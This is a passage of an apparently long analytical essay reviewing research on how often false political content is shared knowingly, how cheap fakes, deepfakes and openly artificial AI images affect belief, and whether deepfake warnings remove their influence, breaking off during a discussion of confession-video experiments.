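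People knew the content was false in a third of the 15 false shares they made after thinking about accuracy. Knowing sharing looks rarer in the experiment as a whole, at a sixth of false shares, partly because people share so much without thinking about whether it is true. If everyone considered accuracy first, false sharing would halve and the proportion shared knowingly would double.

The main worry about the method is that it may undercount knowing sharing, because people like to appear consistent. Someone who has just told a researcher that a headline is inaccurate may be embarrassed to say they would share it anyway. The same person might knowingly share it on Facebook, where nobody asks about accuracy, but the calculation would attribute that to inattention. Others might rate a headline accurate to justify wanting to share it, and the calculation would attribute their sharing to confusion.

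Other experiments by Pennycook and colleagues partly address this. Participants first rated the accuracy of one unrelated, non-political headline, so they had not committed to a view of the headlines that followed. According to MIT News, this reduced the proportion of false headlines they would share from 28% to 22%, while sharing of true ones hardly changed. The reduction was largest for the headlines that people found least plausible. Rating how funny a headline was made no detectable difference to sharing.

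Some sharing therefore comes from inattention. But a single reminder reduced the sharing of false headlines only from 28% to 22%, or by about a fifth, while rating every headline reduced it by half. People may forget a single reminder by the tenth headline. Part of the larger effect may also come from the pressure to be consistent, but these experiments can't show how much.

The estimate has other weaknesses. The main analysis covers only the 398 participants who said they would ever share political content on Facebook, recruited from an online marketplace for small jobs in August 2017. The researchers thought of the three-way division after running the experiment, although they got equivalent results when they analyzed each of its two rounds of data separately. They also had to turn rating scales into yes-or-no answers, so rating a headline "somewhat accurate" counted as believing it, and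 being "slightly likely" to share it counted as sharing it.

It is unclear whether inattentive sharers should count as deceived. Pennycook and colleagues leave open whether they hold no belief about a headline or assume by default that it is true. If they assume it is true, most sharing of false content would involve belief, though perhaps only a shallow kind. If they hold no belief, about two thirds of it would happen without belief, but only a sixth of the total would come from people who think the item is false.

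### Changing belief and watching intentions

If people share misleading claims because they believe them, correcting the belief should make them less willing to share. Kang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,776 South Koreans in September 2022 in *Partisan attitudes and the motivation behind the spread of misleading information*. They chose nuclear power as the topic, which the conservative People Power Party supports and the Democratic Party wants to phase out.

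The International Atomic Energy Agency had projected that nuclear power use would rise from 10% to 12% by 2050 if new technologies spread quickly, and fall to 6% if they did not. Each participant read a statement that mentioned only one of these projections and concluded that phasing out nuclear power either followed or went against the global trend. They rated how true the statement was and how willing they were to share it, from 0 to 100. They then learned about the missing projection and gave both ratings again.

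Among partisans whose side the statement favoured, average belief fell from 64 to 57, about three points less than among independents who had started at the same level. People whose belief fell further also tended to reduce their willingness to share further. After accounting for the change in belief, the researchers estimated that partisans and independents reduced their willingness to share a statement that favoured the partisans' side by practically the same amount. Kang and colleagues conclude that partisanship helps misleading claims spread by protecting people's belief in them. They found no sign that it leads people to share claims they have stopped believing.

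The link between belief and sharing was weak, though. An additional fall in belief of about 26 points (one standard deviation) went with a fall of only about three points in willingness to share. Average willingness to share was 42.7 before the correction and 43.1 after it. Participants could see their earlier answers, so some may have stuck to them to be consistent. But the result also fits the idea that people had reasons to share the statement regardless of whether it was true.

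The test also measured changes, and the analysis adjusted for how willing people were to share at the start. If partisans always need less belief than independents do to share claims that suit their side, they would show the same extra willingness before and after the correction, and the test would miss it. The averages are some evidence of this. After the correction, partisans whom the statement contradicted believed it slightly less than independents did (47 against 49) but were more willing to share it (44 against 38). Belief alone does not explain that difference, though these partisans may share more political material of every kind.

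The null result is fair evidence that partisanship has no large effect on how people revise their willingness to share a half-truth about energy projections, but much weaker evidence about outright fakes. After the correction, the average participant still rated the statement 50, so many were unsure about it rather than convinced that it was false. A one-sided statistic is also easier to defend in an argument than a fabricated video. And the survey took place six months after a presidential election, when Kang and colleagues suspect that party feeling had cooled. It did not specify an audience, so participants may have pictured friends who already agreed with them, whom they had no reason to mislead.

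*Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, also found that belief and sharing go together. Participants were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged that claim as true. As in the experiment by Pennycook's team, they judged whether a claim was true before they were asked about sharing it. That order may have made the two answers match more closely than they would in everyday use.

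### Whether people mean what they say

All these methods rely on people to state their beliefs honestly. If many people only pretend to believe falsehoods that suit them, some of the 33% of sharing that Pennycook's team attributed to confusion was done knowingly. One way to check is to pay people for correct answers, which gives anyone who calls a false claim true just to support their side a financial reason to stop.

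In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) report three studies with 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans. They took 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, rewrote them as short messages and reversed the meaning of half. They measured bias as how much more often people accepted messages that suited their politics than messages that did not.

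In the first study, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each mistake, while the rest received a flat fee. Paying for accuracy reduced the partisan bias by about a third. The second study raised the stakes to $1.50 per answer, and the bias fell by only 22%, even though the remaining bias cost participants an average of $7.20 each.

In the third study, participants neither gained nor lost anything by rating a message false, so they could safely choose that answer when unsure. Most of the bias remained here too, even when the penalty for wrongly accepting a message was three times the reward for correctly accepting one. People seem to have been fairly confident of beliefs that suited their side.

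These experiments measured sincerity and provide little direct evidence about sharing. In the first one, participants pressed a button marked "share" if they thought a message was true, so the experiment could not detect whether they would share something they doubted. Stein and colleagues also chose findings that few participants could have known about. People can hardly feign ignorance about a question they have never come across, so sincerity should be higher here than for famous falsehoods that fact-checkers have already debunked.

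Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, found a similar overall reduction with real headlines. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, offering up to a dollar for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%. But almost all of the change came from true headlines that favoured the other party, of which participants in the first experiment accepted 38% without payment and 52% with it. Across the four experiments, payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, including those that favoured the participant's own side.

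This detail matters more than the overall reduction for judging how much false content is shared knowingly. Payment mostly made people stop rejecting inconvenient truths. If people had been pretending to believe congenial falsehoods, payment should have made many of them stop that too. Payment also had little effect on how well people distinguished true from false headlines when deciding what to share. Rathje and colleagues found a small improvement when they pooled the experiments, but it was inconsistent across them.

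The two teams' results on false claims differ. In the first study by Stein and colleagues, payment reduced acceptance of congenial false messages from 52% to 42%, about a fifth, and in their second study by about an eighth. One explanation is that every answer affected pay in their studies, while participants in the other team's experiments earned nothing unless they got at least 13 of 16 right, and they typically got about 11.

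People may give fewer wrong answers when paid for accuracy because they stop pretending, but also because they think harder. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues spent slightly longer on each headline when they could earn a bonus, so part of the change may come from people correcting an honest first impression. Payment may also leave some pretence undetected, because a committed partisan may be willing to give up a dollar or two for the cause.

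### The inauguration photographs

The best evidence that people knowingly give wrong answers comes from a survey question that required no prior knowledge. Schaffner and Luks surveyed 1,388 Americans in January 2017, days after Sean Spicer claimed that Trump's inauguration had drawn a record crowd (*This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, 2017). They showed everyone two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's crowd and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration.

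Half of the sample had to say which photograph came from which inauguration. Forty-one per cent of Trump voters got this wrong, compared with 8% of Clinton voters and 21% of people who had not voted. Many of the mistakes were presumably honest, since a Trump supporter who hadn't seen the pictures before would guess that the larger crowd was his. The other half only had to say which photograph had more people in it. Fifteen per cent of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2% of Clinton voters and 3% of non-voters.

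If about 3% of people get such a question wrong through carelessness, around 12% of Trump voters contradicted what they could see for some other reason. Schaffner and Luks conclude that these people were expressing support for Trump. A few may have suspected a doctored photograph, or answered the broader question of whose inauguration drew more people, but sincere error seems unlikely to explain most of the 12%.

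Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the test more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, but smaller. Dolan (2024) reports in *Expressive responding* that Ross and Levy surveyed 1,018 people in October 2019, and that strong Republicans chose the wrong photograph more often than people who only leaned Republican. One would expect a smaller effect if people cheer for their side most when a controversy is fresh.

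The photographs were close to an ideal occasion for cheering, because the president's spokesman had just made the claim, the public was arguing about it, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Expressive responding seems to be less common on questions where fewer of these conditions hold. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which the political scientist Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet published. Without a bonus, Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations. A $2 bonus for a correct prediction reduced the gap only to 0.38, a change that could easily be due to chance. Graham added that about 40% of published estimates of expressive responding show no effect.

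Another test uses invented falsehoods, which nobody can really have heard before. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, used them in an eight-wave panel survey during and after the 2020 election. CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, a summary from Nisbet's research centre, explains that the plausible claims came in pairs, one critical of Democrats and one of Republicans. Most people did not say they had seen or believed the claim that suited their side. Partisan differences grew as election day approached and shrank soon afterwards. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to motivated reasoning, though a temporary rise in cheering would look similar. The invented claims also had no famous politician behind them, so respondents had less to gain from endorsing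 them.

Sincere belief can depend on loyalty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which Tyler Hubeny and colleagues used a sham personality test to assign Americans at random to "Team Spain", "Team Greece" or no team. People became more willing to accept statements that flattered their new team, such as a claim that Spain had more Nobel laureates than Greece. Because assignment was random, differences in what the teams already knew can't explain this, though participants may have been cheering for their team rather than reporting what they believed. If their answers were sincere, the wish to support a group can create beliefs within minutes. Someone who shares a fake because of such a belief is deceived, even though the belief comes largely from loyalty.

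### From headlines to AI-generated images

None of these experiments used AI-generated images or video, and the inauguration photographs were genuine, so applying the experiments' percentages to synthetic media is guesswork.

Realistic video may convince more people than a headline does, which would raise the proportion of false sharing that comes from mistaken belief. But AI images are often beautiful, funny or moving, and people may share them for that reason without thinking of them as claims. The proportion also depends heavily on which images a study counts. Almost everyone who shares a picture of Trump cuddling ducks knows it is artificial, so a study that included such pictures would find a lot of knowing sharing and very little attempt to mislead.

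The usual question about accuracy would not work well for pictures either. One person might call the Hurricane Helene picture inaccurate because AI made it, while another might call it accurate because children really did suffer in the flood. Researchers studying images would have to ask separately whether the picture records a real event, whether its message is true and whether the participant would share it. Ideally, they would ask some participants only about sharing, to see how much the other questions change people's answers.

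### A plausible range

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), includes a model in which people can share misinformation either because they believe it or independently of belief, but it does not estimate how much sharing happens each way. The experiment by Pennycook and colleagues is the natural starting point for an estimate, because it counts individual decisions to share. In the survey by Littrell and colleagues, 14% of respondents admitted to knowingly sharing false content. This is close to the experiment's 16%, but probably by coincidence, since the survey counted people rather than decisions.

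The other evidence helps show how far off the 16% might be. The figures below are rough, and the assumption about careless or mocking participants is only illustrative.

| Assumption | Share of false sharing that is knowing |
|---|---|
| A third of the apparent knowing sharers answered carelessly or wanted to mock the headline | 11% |
| The experiment is right as it stands | 16% |
| A fifth of the people who rated a shared falsehood accurate were pretending | 22% |
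| A fifth were pretending, and inattention explains only as much as a single reminder removed | 52% |

The assumption that a fifth were pretending comes from the largest fall in belief in congenial falsehoods in Stein and colleagues' first two studies. It is probably too high, given that Rathje and colleagues found no reliable fall. The 52% is more like an upper limit, because one reminder at the start of a survey is bound to miss many inattentive people. It seems most likely that between 10% and 25% of decisions to share false political headlines are made knowingly. A figure of 40% would be surprising, but the evidence does not rule it out.

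These estimates give every participant equal weight, and social media does not. Suppose that a fraction *q* of users share false items knowingly, and that each of them posts *r* times as many false items as anyone else. Their part of all false posts is

*qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*)

If 5% of the users who share false posts do so knowingly, and they share them ten times as often as the others, they account for about a third of false posts. If each of their posts also reaches five times as many people, they account for over 70% of the views.

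Sharing of false content seems to be concentrated among relatively few people. Littrell and colleagues cite earlier research in which a small number of accounts produced most online misinformation, and the habitual sharers in the experiments by Ceylan's team also accounted for far more than their share. But people who share a lot of false content don't necessarily know it is false. Some post out of habit, and a fanatic who believes every rumour may post more than a cynic.

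People who knowingly share false content may have disproportionate influence. Those who admitted to it in the survey by Littrell and colleagues were unusually active in politics. Van der Linden and colleagues describe celebrities and prominent politicians as one of the main routes by which false content goes viral, and a survey of a thousand ordinary people will include few, if any, of them. Suppose a commentator with a million followers posts a picture they know is fake, and a thousand followers repost it because they believe it. A perfect survey of everyone who shared the picture would find that 99.9% believed it was real, even though those followers might never have seen it without the commentator's post.

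## Crude fakes and openly artificial images

Some damaging fakes look crude or took almost no skill to make, but the two don't always go together. A fake can take two minutes to make and still look completely real when nearly all of it is real. Harm from an easily made fake therefore doesn't show that belief matters little, since the fake may have fooled people.

The best-known example is a May 2019 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Someone slowed footage of her speaking at a public event to about three quarters of normal speed, so that she sounded drunk. The video drew millions of views on Facebook. Rudy Giuliani, who was Donald Trump's lawyer at the time, shared it and asked what was wrong with her, then deleted his post.

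When Paris and Donovan introduced the term "cheap fake" later that year, they argued that "successfully deceptive" media had never required advanced technology. They were writing about simple fakes that people believe, so it would be odd to cite the success of those fakes as evidence that harm doesn't require belief.

A real clip with a false caption is even easier to make. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, judge from earlier research that this is the most common kind of visual disinformation, followed by cheap fakes and then deepfakes. For example, people have passed off footage of other conflicts as Russian attacks on Ukraine. A viewer who checks such a clip for signs of editing will find none, because only the caption is false.

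### Comparing techniques

Weikmann and her colleagues tested how much the technique matters. They started with a 2021 interview in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, stressed the importance of Christian values in Europe. In spring 2023, 802 Austrians each saw one of four versions of a Facebook post:

- the original clip with an accurate caption
- the same clip with a caption stating that von der Leyen "openly admits" that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome
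- a cheap fake with the same false caption, which spliced in audio from other interviews so that she said Christian refugees were welcome
- a deepfake with the same false caption, in which an app matched her lips to a voice imitator, who said that Christian refugees were "particularly welcome"

Participants then rated the post's credibility, von der Leyen's integrity and the false claim that she favours giving preference to Christian refugees. These are the averages on scales from 1 to 7:

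| Version | Credibility of the post | Belief in the false claim | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| False caption | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheap fake | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

(The article prints the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its other figures only fit together if the average was 2.73.)

Participants found the deepfake, the most sophisticated version, the least credible. Those who saw either the deepfake or the cheap fake were still more inclined to accept the false claim than those who saw the authentic post. Weikmann and colleagues suggest that people remembered seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words, and that this memory outweighed their doubts about the clip. In a further analysis, they found no sign that credibility ratings explained the fakes' effect on belief.

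The harm measured here was itself a false belief, so the result doesn't show that belief is irrelevant. Participants distrusted the post and still became more likely to think that von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees. This is evidence against the strict version of the deception view, but not against the looser version, on which any false belief is enough. Nobody had told the participants that the clip was fake, so a low rating reflects suspicion rather than knowledge.

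The false caption had no statistically significant effect on belief, but this doesn't show that false captions are harmless. The caption raised average belief by 0.40 points, compared with 0.54 for the deepfake, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With about 200 people per version, the experiment was too small to rank the two. The experiment also measured belief with a single question that closely resembled the fakes' message, so some participants may have been recalling the post rather than stating a view. The averages were near the middle of the scale, so the fakes seem to have left many people unsure rather than convinced.

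*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) provides better evidence that crude fakes work through belief. In an experiment with 2,085 participants, fake videos suggested that an innocent politician was involved in a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. Both cheap fakes and deepfakes substantially worsened people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions toward the politician, while text-only fakes did not. But a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and eliminated some of it. If viewers hadn't cared whether the scandal was real, learning that it wasn't should have done little for the politician's reputation.

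Other researchers have found less difference between video and text. *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025) reports two experiments, with 874 and 733 participants, in which edited videos were no more credible than false text or images, though they could mislead people when other users endorsed them. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments from 2020 with 5,724 Americans, which produced little evidence that deepfakes are uniquely able to fool voters.

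The findings may differ because Dan's politician was fictitious, so participants knew almost nothing about the politician beyond what they saw in the experiment. The 2020 research involved real candidates, about whom many people already had firm opinions. The topic may also matter. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false text, AI images or real videos taken out of context. The videos were the most credible format for claims about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but format made no difference for claims about Flight MH370, the airliner that disappeared in 2014.

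The low credibility of deepfakes in some of these experiments probably won't last. Weikmann and colleagues made theirs with a face-swapping app and describe the result as "decent but not flawless". They cite other experiments in which high-quality deepfakes were about as credible as authentic video, and the tools have improved a great deal since 2023. Real footage with a false caption will still look real. We can therefore infer little about whether viewers believed a fake from how easy it was to make.

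### Images that do not pretend to be real

Openly artificial images are a harder test for the deception view, because nobody presents them as records of events. The blog post *How dangerous are deepfakes?* (2023) quotes an essay from the same year, which argued that realistic AI videos that actually deceive people "barely exist" and that cartoonish memes express a worldview better. The first claim looks dated after cases such as the Lancaster bridge picture, but the second has held up.

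*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) studied how people used AI around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, through interviews with 35 people in Taiwan and 37 in India. The Taiwanese participants were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. Those in India also included people who make political content, such as influencers and campaign consultants.

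AI portrayals of politicians differ in whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden, and in whether they promote or denigrate the politician. A label or watermark can make the use of AI obvious, but a cartoonish or exaggerated style does so more often.

| | Obvious | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | "Soft fakes", such as Narendra Modi's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as speeches dubbed into other languages |
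| **Derogatory** | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about life's failures | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to add controversial statements |

Daepp and colleagues reserve the word "deepfake" for portrayals that are both hidden and derogatory, which is much narrower than the usual meaning. Their definition helps identify attacks, but it could make promotional fakes seem more honest than they are. A voter who hears a synthetic recording of a candidate speaking her language fluently may believe that he learned it, even if he approved the recording.

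### Why creators make the artifice obvious

The Indian creators had several reasons for making their use of AI obvious. One was legal risk, since a convincing fake of a politician could lead to a defamation charge. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs a synthetic media company, stopped making deepfakes for a time after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal and Modi condemned the technology. He later added visible watermarks to his work and signed a transparency pledge with other technologists.

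Another reason was reputation. Balram Vishwakarma, who founded a social media marketing firm, said that the industry was small and that he would get no more work if people caught him doing something shady.

Creators also thought they lost little by being open about their images being artificial. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said he had made a candidate's picture "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it wasn't real. He said people who understood its message "do not care whether the image is real".

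This is interesting testimony, but Shrivastav sells political communication and has reason to think it works. Daepp and colleagues interviewed mostly experts and elites and did not measure the effects on voters. Nor does the choice to be open show that deception would have added nothing. Suppose a hidden fake is worth *H* to a creator, an obviously artificial image is worth *O*, and *R* is the expected legal and reputational cost of the hidden fake. A creator who chooses the obvious image shows only that

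*O* > *H* − *R*

If *R* is large, this can hold even when the hidden fake would have been far more persuasive. Troll groups and content farms can discard an account and start another, so their *R* is much smaller. Daepp and colleagues explain the spread of scam adverts similarly. Scammers are already breaking the law, so using a deepfake adds little to their risk.

### How common these images are

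Deceptive attacks were a small minority in a sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, classified 78.3% of the sample as unrealistic. Unrealistic praise made up 43.5% of the sample, unrealistic attacks 34.8%, realistic attacks 11.6%, and realistic praise 10.1%.

The sample came from a database of known incidents, which probably undercounts successful deception because a fake that fools everyone doesn't get recorded as a fake. Openly artificial images, such as a picture of a candidate as Darth Vader, are easy to recognise. Still, the bias would have to be very large for realistic attacks to actually be the most common type.

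For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the days around the vote, rather than relying on reported incidents. An AI detector flagged 5.9% of the images. In a test on images from the same data, the detector caught 77.9% of AI images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. If those rates held throughout, about 6.6% of the images were AI-generated, and roughly one in eight flagged images was real.

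The researchers then used a second AI model to classify the flagged images by their apparent message. About half (49.4%) were either non-political or "benign", a category that includes satire and political symbolism. This figure only approximates the share of openly artificial images, because a cartoon mocking a politician could be classified as "defamatory" instead.

The flagged images also attracted little attention. They made up 7.9% of the images on X but received 0.5% of views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. However, Livernoche and colleagues found that realistic fabrications received more views than most other political categories, though fewer than benign images. They may have spread further because they were believable, but their subjects may also have been more newsworthy.

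Low average reach is a poor guide to what these images do within a particular community. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) identified 66 AI images among about 900 collected between April and July 2024 from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Recognisable figures appeared in 69.7% of the AI images, racist elements in 28.8%, antisemitic content in 28.8% and Nazi imagery in 9.1%, with some images in several categories. One parodied a Pixar film poster to mock Jewish families. Nobody would mistake it for a photograph, but that doesn't make it less hateful.

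These percentages don't describe 4chan as a whole. More than 800 of the 900 images came from an account on X that reposts the forum's material, and whoever runs it may favour the most shocking pictures.

### Use by European politicians

Established parties and governments now publish such images too. During Germany's election campaign in early 2025, Alice Weidel, leader of the far-right party AfD, posted a video of a blue-eyed toddler among Christmas lights and a young woman walking home alone at night without fear. EDMO's *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters* reports that the scenes were AI-generated and that Weidel asked viewers whether they remembered how beautiful Germany once was.

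The AfD has since developed software that uses commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to make provocative posts. The investigative outlet Correctiv found that Weidel's channels already use it, according to The Irish Times' *AI software that generates ‘rage bait’ developed by Germany’s far-right AfD* (2026).

Stephanie Geise, a communication researcher at the University of Bremen, argues in ZeMKI's *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026) that far-right parties have "fewer qualms" about ethically questionable methods. Similarly, in the Canadian figures, the detector flagged 9.2% of images from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% from left-leaning ones. But both sides use synthetic media. Wack and colleagues describe White House pictures of Trump as Superman and a Jedi, and also an unrealistic AI attack by Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of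 California, on Trump's ballroom renovation.

### What an image can do without deceiving anyone

Neither ridicule nor praise requires belief. Viewers of the Bollywood scene know that the opposition leaders never acted in it, but may still come to associate them with failure. Supporters can also rally around a picture. In 2024, some of Trump's supporters shared AI images of him with P'Nut, an Instagram-famous squirrel that New York officials had seized and killed. The pictures turned a complaint about government overreach into a joke that supporters could share. Wack and colleagues suggest that such images strengthen people's attachment to a candidate, but they counted and classified images without testing their effects. The next section covers experiments on how fakes affect people who know they are fake.

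An AI image can also draw attention to a real event without needing to deceive anyone. In June 2024, after gunmen attacked a bus carrying Hindu pilgrims in Reasi, in northern India, people adapted a globally viral AI image to publicize the attack.

Weidel's video set a theme in a more questionable way. It invites viewers to conclude that Germany used to be safe and happy and no longer is. They did not need to believe that the toddler existed, just as they don't believe that the family in a cereal advert is real. But someone who accepts the comparison because of invented scenes may form a false belief about the country, even while knowing that the scenes are artificial.

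Large numbers of images can also mislead people about public opinion. Taiwanese defenders told Daepp and colleagues that they worried less about single deceptions than about efforts to make some narratives look more popular and crowd out others. The researchers cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a message as a genuine consensus when AI had varied its wording than when accounts posted identical copies. That experiment tested text, but a hundred different cartoons of the same politician might create a similar impression. Viewers could recognise every cartoon as artificial and still overestimate how many people were attacking him.

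A Dutch case shows how hard it is to tell what openly artificial images add. In 2025, two MPs from the far-right PVV were running a Facebook page that often posted AI images of Frans Timmermans, the leader of the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. Some showed him in handcuffs, and others showed him stealing money from white people's bags to give to refugees. Universiteit Leiden's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025) notes that the images often drew angry and threatening replies, including death threats. GroenLinks-PvdA reported the MPs to the police, and DutchReview's *Two right-wing PVV MPs caught creating fake AI images of opposition leader* reports that the PVV's leader, Geert Wilders, apologised.

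Few people can have mistaken the theft scene for a news photograph, though an arrest is easier to believe. People replied to the images with fury, but a page devoted to attacking Timmermans would attract people who already hated him, so the images may have added much less harm than the replies suggest. There was also some deception about who ran the page. According to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025), the newspaper de Volkskrant found that the MPs had managed it secretly, so followers could mistake a politicians' campaign for the work of ordinary citizens.

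### How an open image becomes a deceptive one

Whether an image is openly artificial depends partly on its context, which copies often lose. When someone saves the picture and posts it again, the caption disappears, and viewers can no longer see that it came from a well-known satirical account. Someone can also crop out a watermark in a corner. An exaggerated style lasts better because every copy shows it.

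In 2018, BuzzFeed published a deepfake of Barack Obama as a warning about the technology. Partway through, the video shows that the comedian Jordan Peele is supplying the words. Anyone who cuts the video before that point removes the disclosure and is left with an ordinary deepfake.

The maker may also publish an artificial image without a visible label. In September 2026, a Russian embassy shared a picture of Vladimir Putin taking a selfie with other leaders at a summit of the BRICS countries. Summers reports in *Russian embassy's Putin selfie is an AI-generated fake* that two of the leaders shown had not attended. The picture contained an invisible watermark, which a fact-checker could detect with the right software but someone scrolling past would not see. The embassy may have thought of the picture as a bit of fun, but the news agency AAP still had to check it as a supposed photograph.

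Another picture showed European leaders sitting obediently at the White House, where they had met Trump on 18 August 2025. Tonello's *The Spread of Deepfakes in Digital Networks* describes how it circulated widely with the claim that it dated from that day. Such a picture, presented as a cartoon, expresses the opinion that Europe had submitted to Trump, but the claim about its date turns it into false evidence for that opinion.

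Copies can account for most of the deception even when the original is clearly labelled. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100,000 people see a labelled picture and 1% of them overlook the label and think it is real. Unlabelled copies then reach another 40,000 people and fool 25% of them. The original has deceived 1,000 people and the copies 10,000. A picture can therefore deceive many people even if its maker was honest with the first audience. A picture of Trump as Superman carries much less of this risk than a realistic picture of him in a hospital bed with "satire" written in the caption.

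## How a fake influences people who know it is fake

Even if every copy of a picture kept its label, the picture could still affect people who read and believed the label. Psychologists call this continued influence, the effect that information still has on people's judgement after they learn it is false. The problem is older than AI, and Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, cite research on jurors, whose verdicts can reflect evidence the judge told them to disregard.

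One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a fabricated accusation. People who learn that the accusation is fake no longer know who committed the crime. They find this uncomfortable and keep relying on the accusation because they have nothing to replace it with. This explanation makes sense for an unsolved crime, but much less for a picture of Trump cuddling ducks, because learning that the picture is fake leaves nothing to explain.

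A fake could also influence people in ways that don't depend on a gap:

- Viewers may come to associate a person with an act, so that a politician's name brings a bribe to mind.
- The fake may provoke an emotion, such as disgust, that outlasts any belief in it.
- Viewers may remember a vivid scene but forget that it came from a fake.
- Viewers may infer that the fake shows something true in general, for example that politicians of this kind take bribes.

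Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What should happen over time | What should weaken the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the story | It lasts until someone fills the gap | Another credible culprit |
| Association | It fades slowly | Repeatedly seeing the person in other contexts |
| Emotion | It fades within hours or days | Time |
| Memory without its source | It grows as people forget the warning | A reminder that the scene was fake |
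| General inference | It lasts as long as the inference seems sound | Evidence about the general claim |

Three of these still involve belief. Someone who forgets that a scene was fake ends up thinking it happened, so they are deceived in the ordinary way, only later. People who fill a gap or draw a general lesson also form a belief that may be false. Only association and emotion could do harm without any false belief, so only they are potential counterexamples to the looser version of the deception view.

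### The confession videos

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments in which they warned some viewers about a deepfake. In the first, 175 Americans read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official, and watched a one-minute video that looked like a secret recording made in a bar. Before the video, 75 of them read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". They then watched a deepfake in which Carter admitted taking a bribe. The other 100, the control group, got no warning and saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

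Everyone then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint meant "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no real evidence. The second experiment, with 275 people, added viewers who got no warning and viewers who got only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. It also included groups who watched a real video with the same script.

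| What participants saw | Average guilt rating, experiment 1 | Average guilt rating, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control video | −0.40 | −0.29 |
| Deepfake with specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Deepfake with general warning | Not tested | 0.73 |
| Deepfake with no warning | Not tested | 2.14 |

In the second experiment, viewers of the deepfake who got no warning were 2.43 points above the controls, and those who got the specific warning were 0.91 points above them. The warning removed a little over 60% of the effect, but the true figure could be quite different because each group had fewer than 50 people.

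Some viewers may not have believed the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who said the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, these 52 people also averaged 0.87. In the second, the 47 who had seen either warning and said the video was a deepfake averaged 0.43, only just significantly higher than the controls. When asked to explain their ratings, 28 of the 52 and 21 of the 47 gave what the video showed as their reason for judging Carter guilty.

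The average of 0.87 probably reflects two groups with very different answers, rather than mild suspicion among all the viewers. If those 28 people averaged 2 ("probably yes") and the other 24 averaged −0.4, like the controls, the whole group would average 0.89. Many viewers may have dismissed the video completely while others relied on it almost as much as if they had seen no warning.

The people who accepted the warning were not all certain, either. They included anyone who answered at least "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. Let *f* be the probability that a viewer gives to the video being fake, and *g* the probability they would give to Carter's guilt without it. If a real confession would settle the matter, their credence in his guilt should be

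(1 − *f*) + *f* × *g*

With *f* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.4, this comes to 0.52. A viewer who thinks the video is probably fake can therefore reasonably go from thinking Carter is probably innocent to thinking he is slightly more likely guilty than not. Remaining doubt that the video is fake may explain part of the effect, but it poorly explains why anyone who was sure the video was fake still called him guilty.

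The attention check may also have inflated the effect. The researchers excluded viewers of the deepfake who could not say where Carter had hidden the money, which he reveals in the closing seconds. Someone who stopped listening after reading that the video was fake would fail this check. The first experiment ended with 100 controls but only 75 warned viewers, which fits that possibility.

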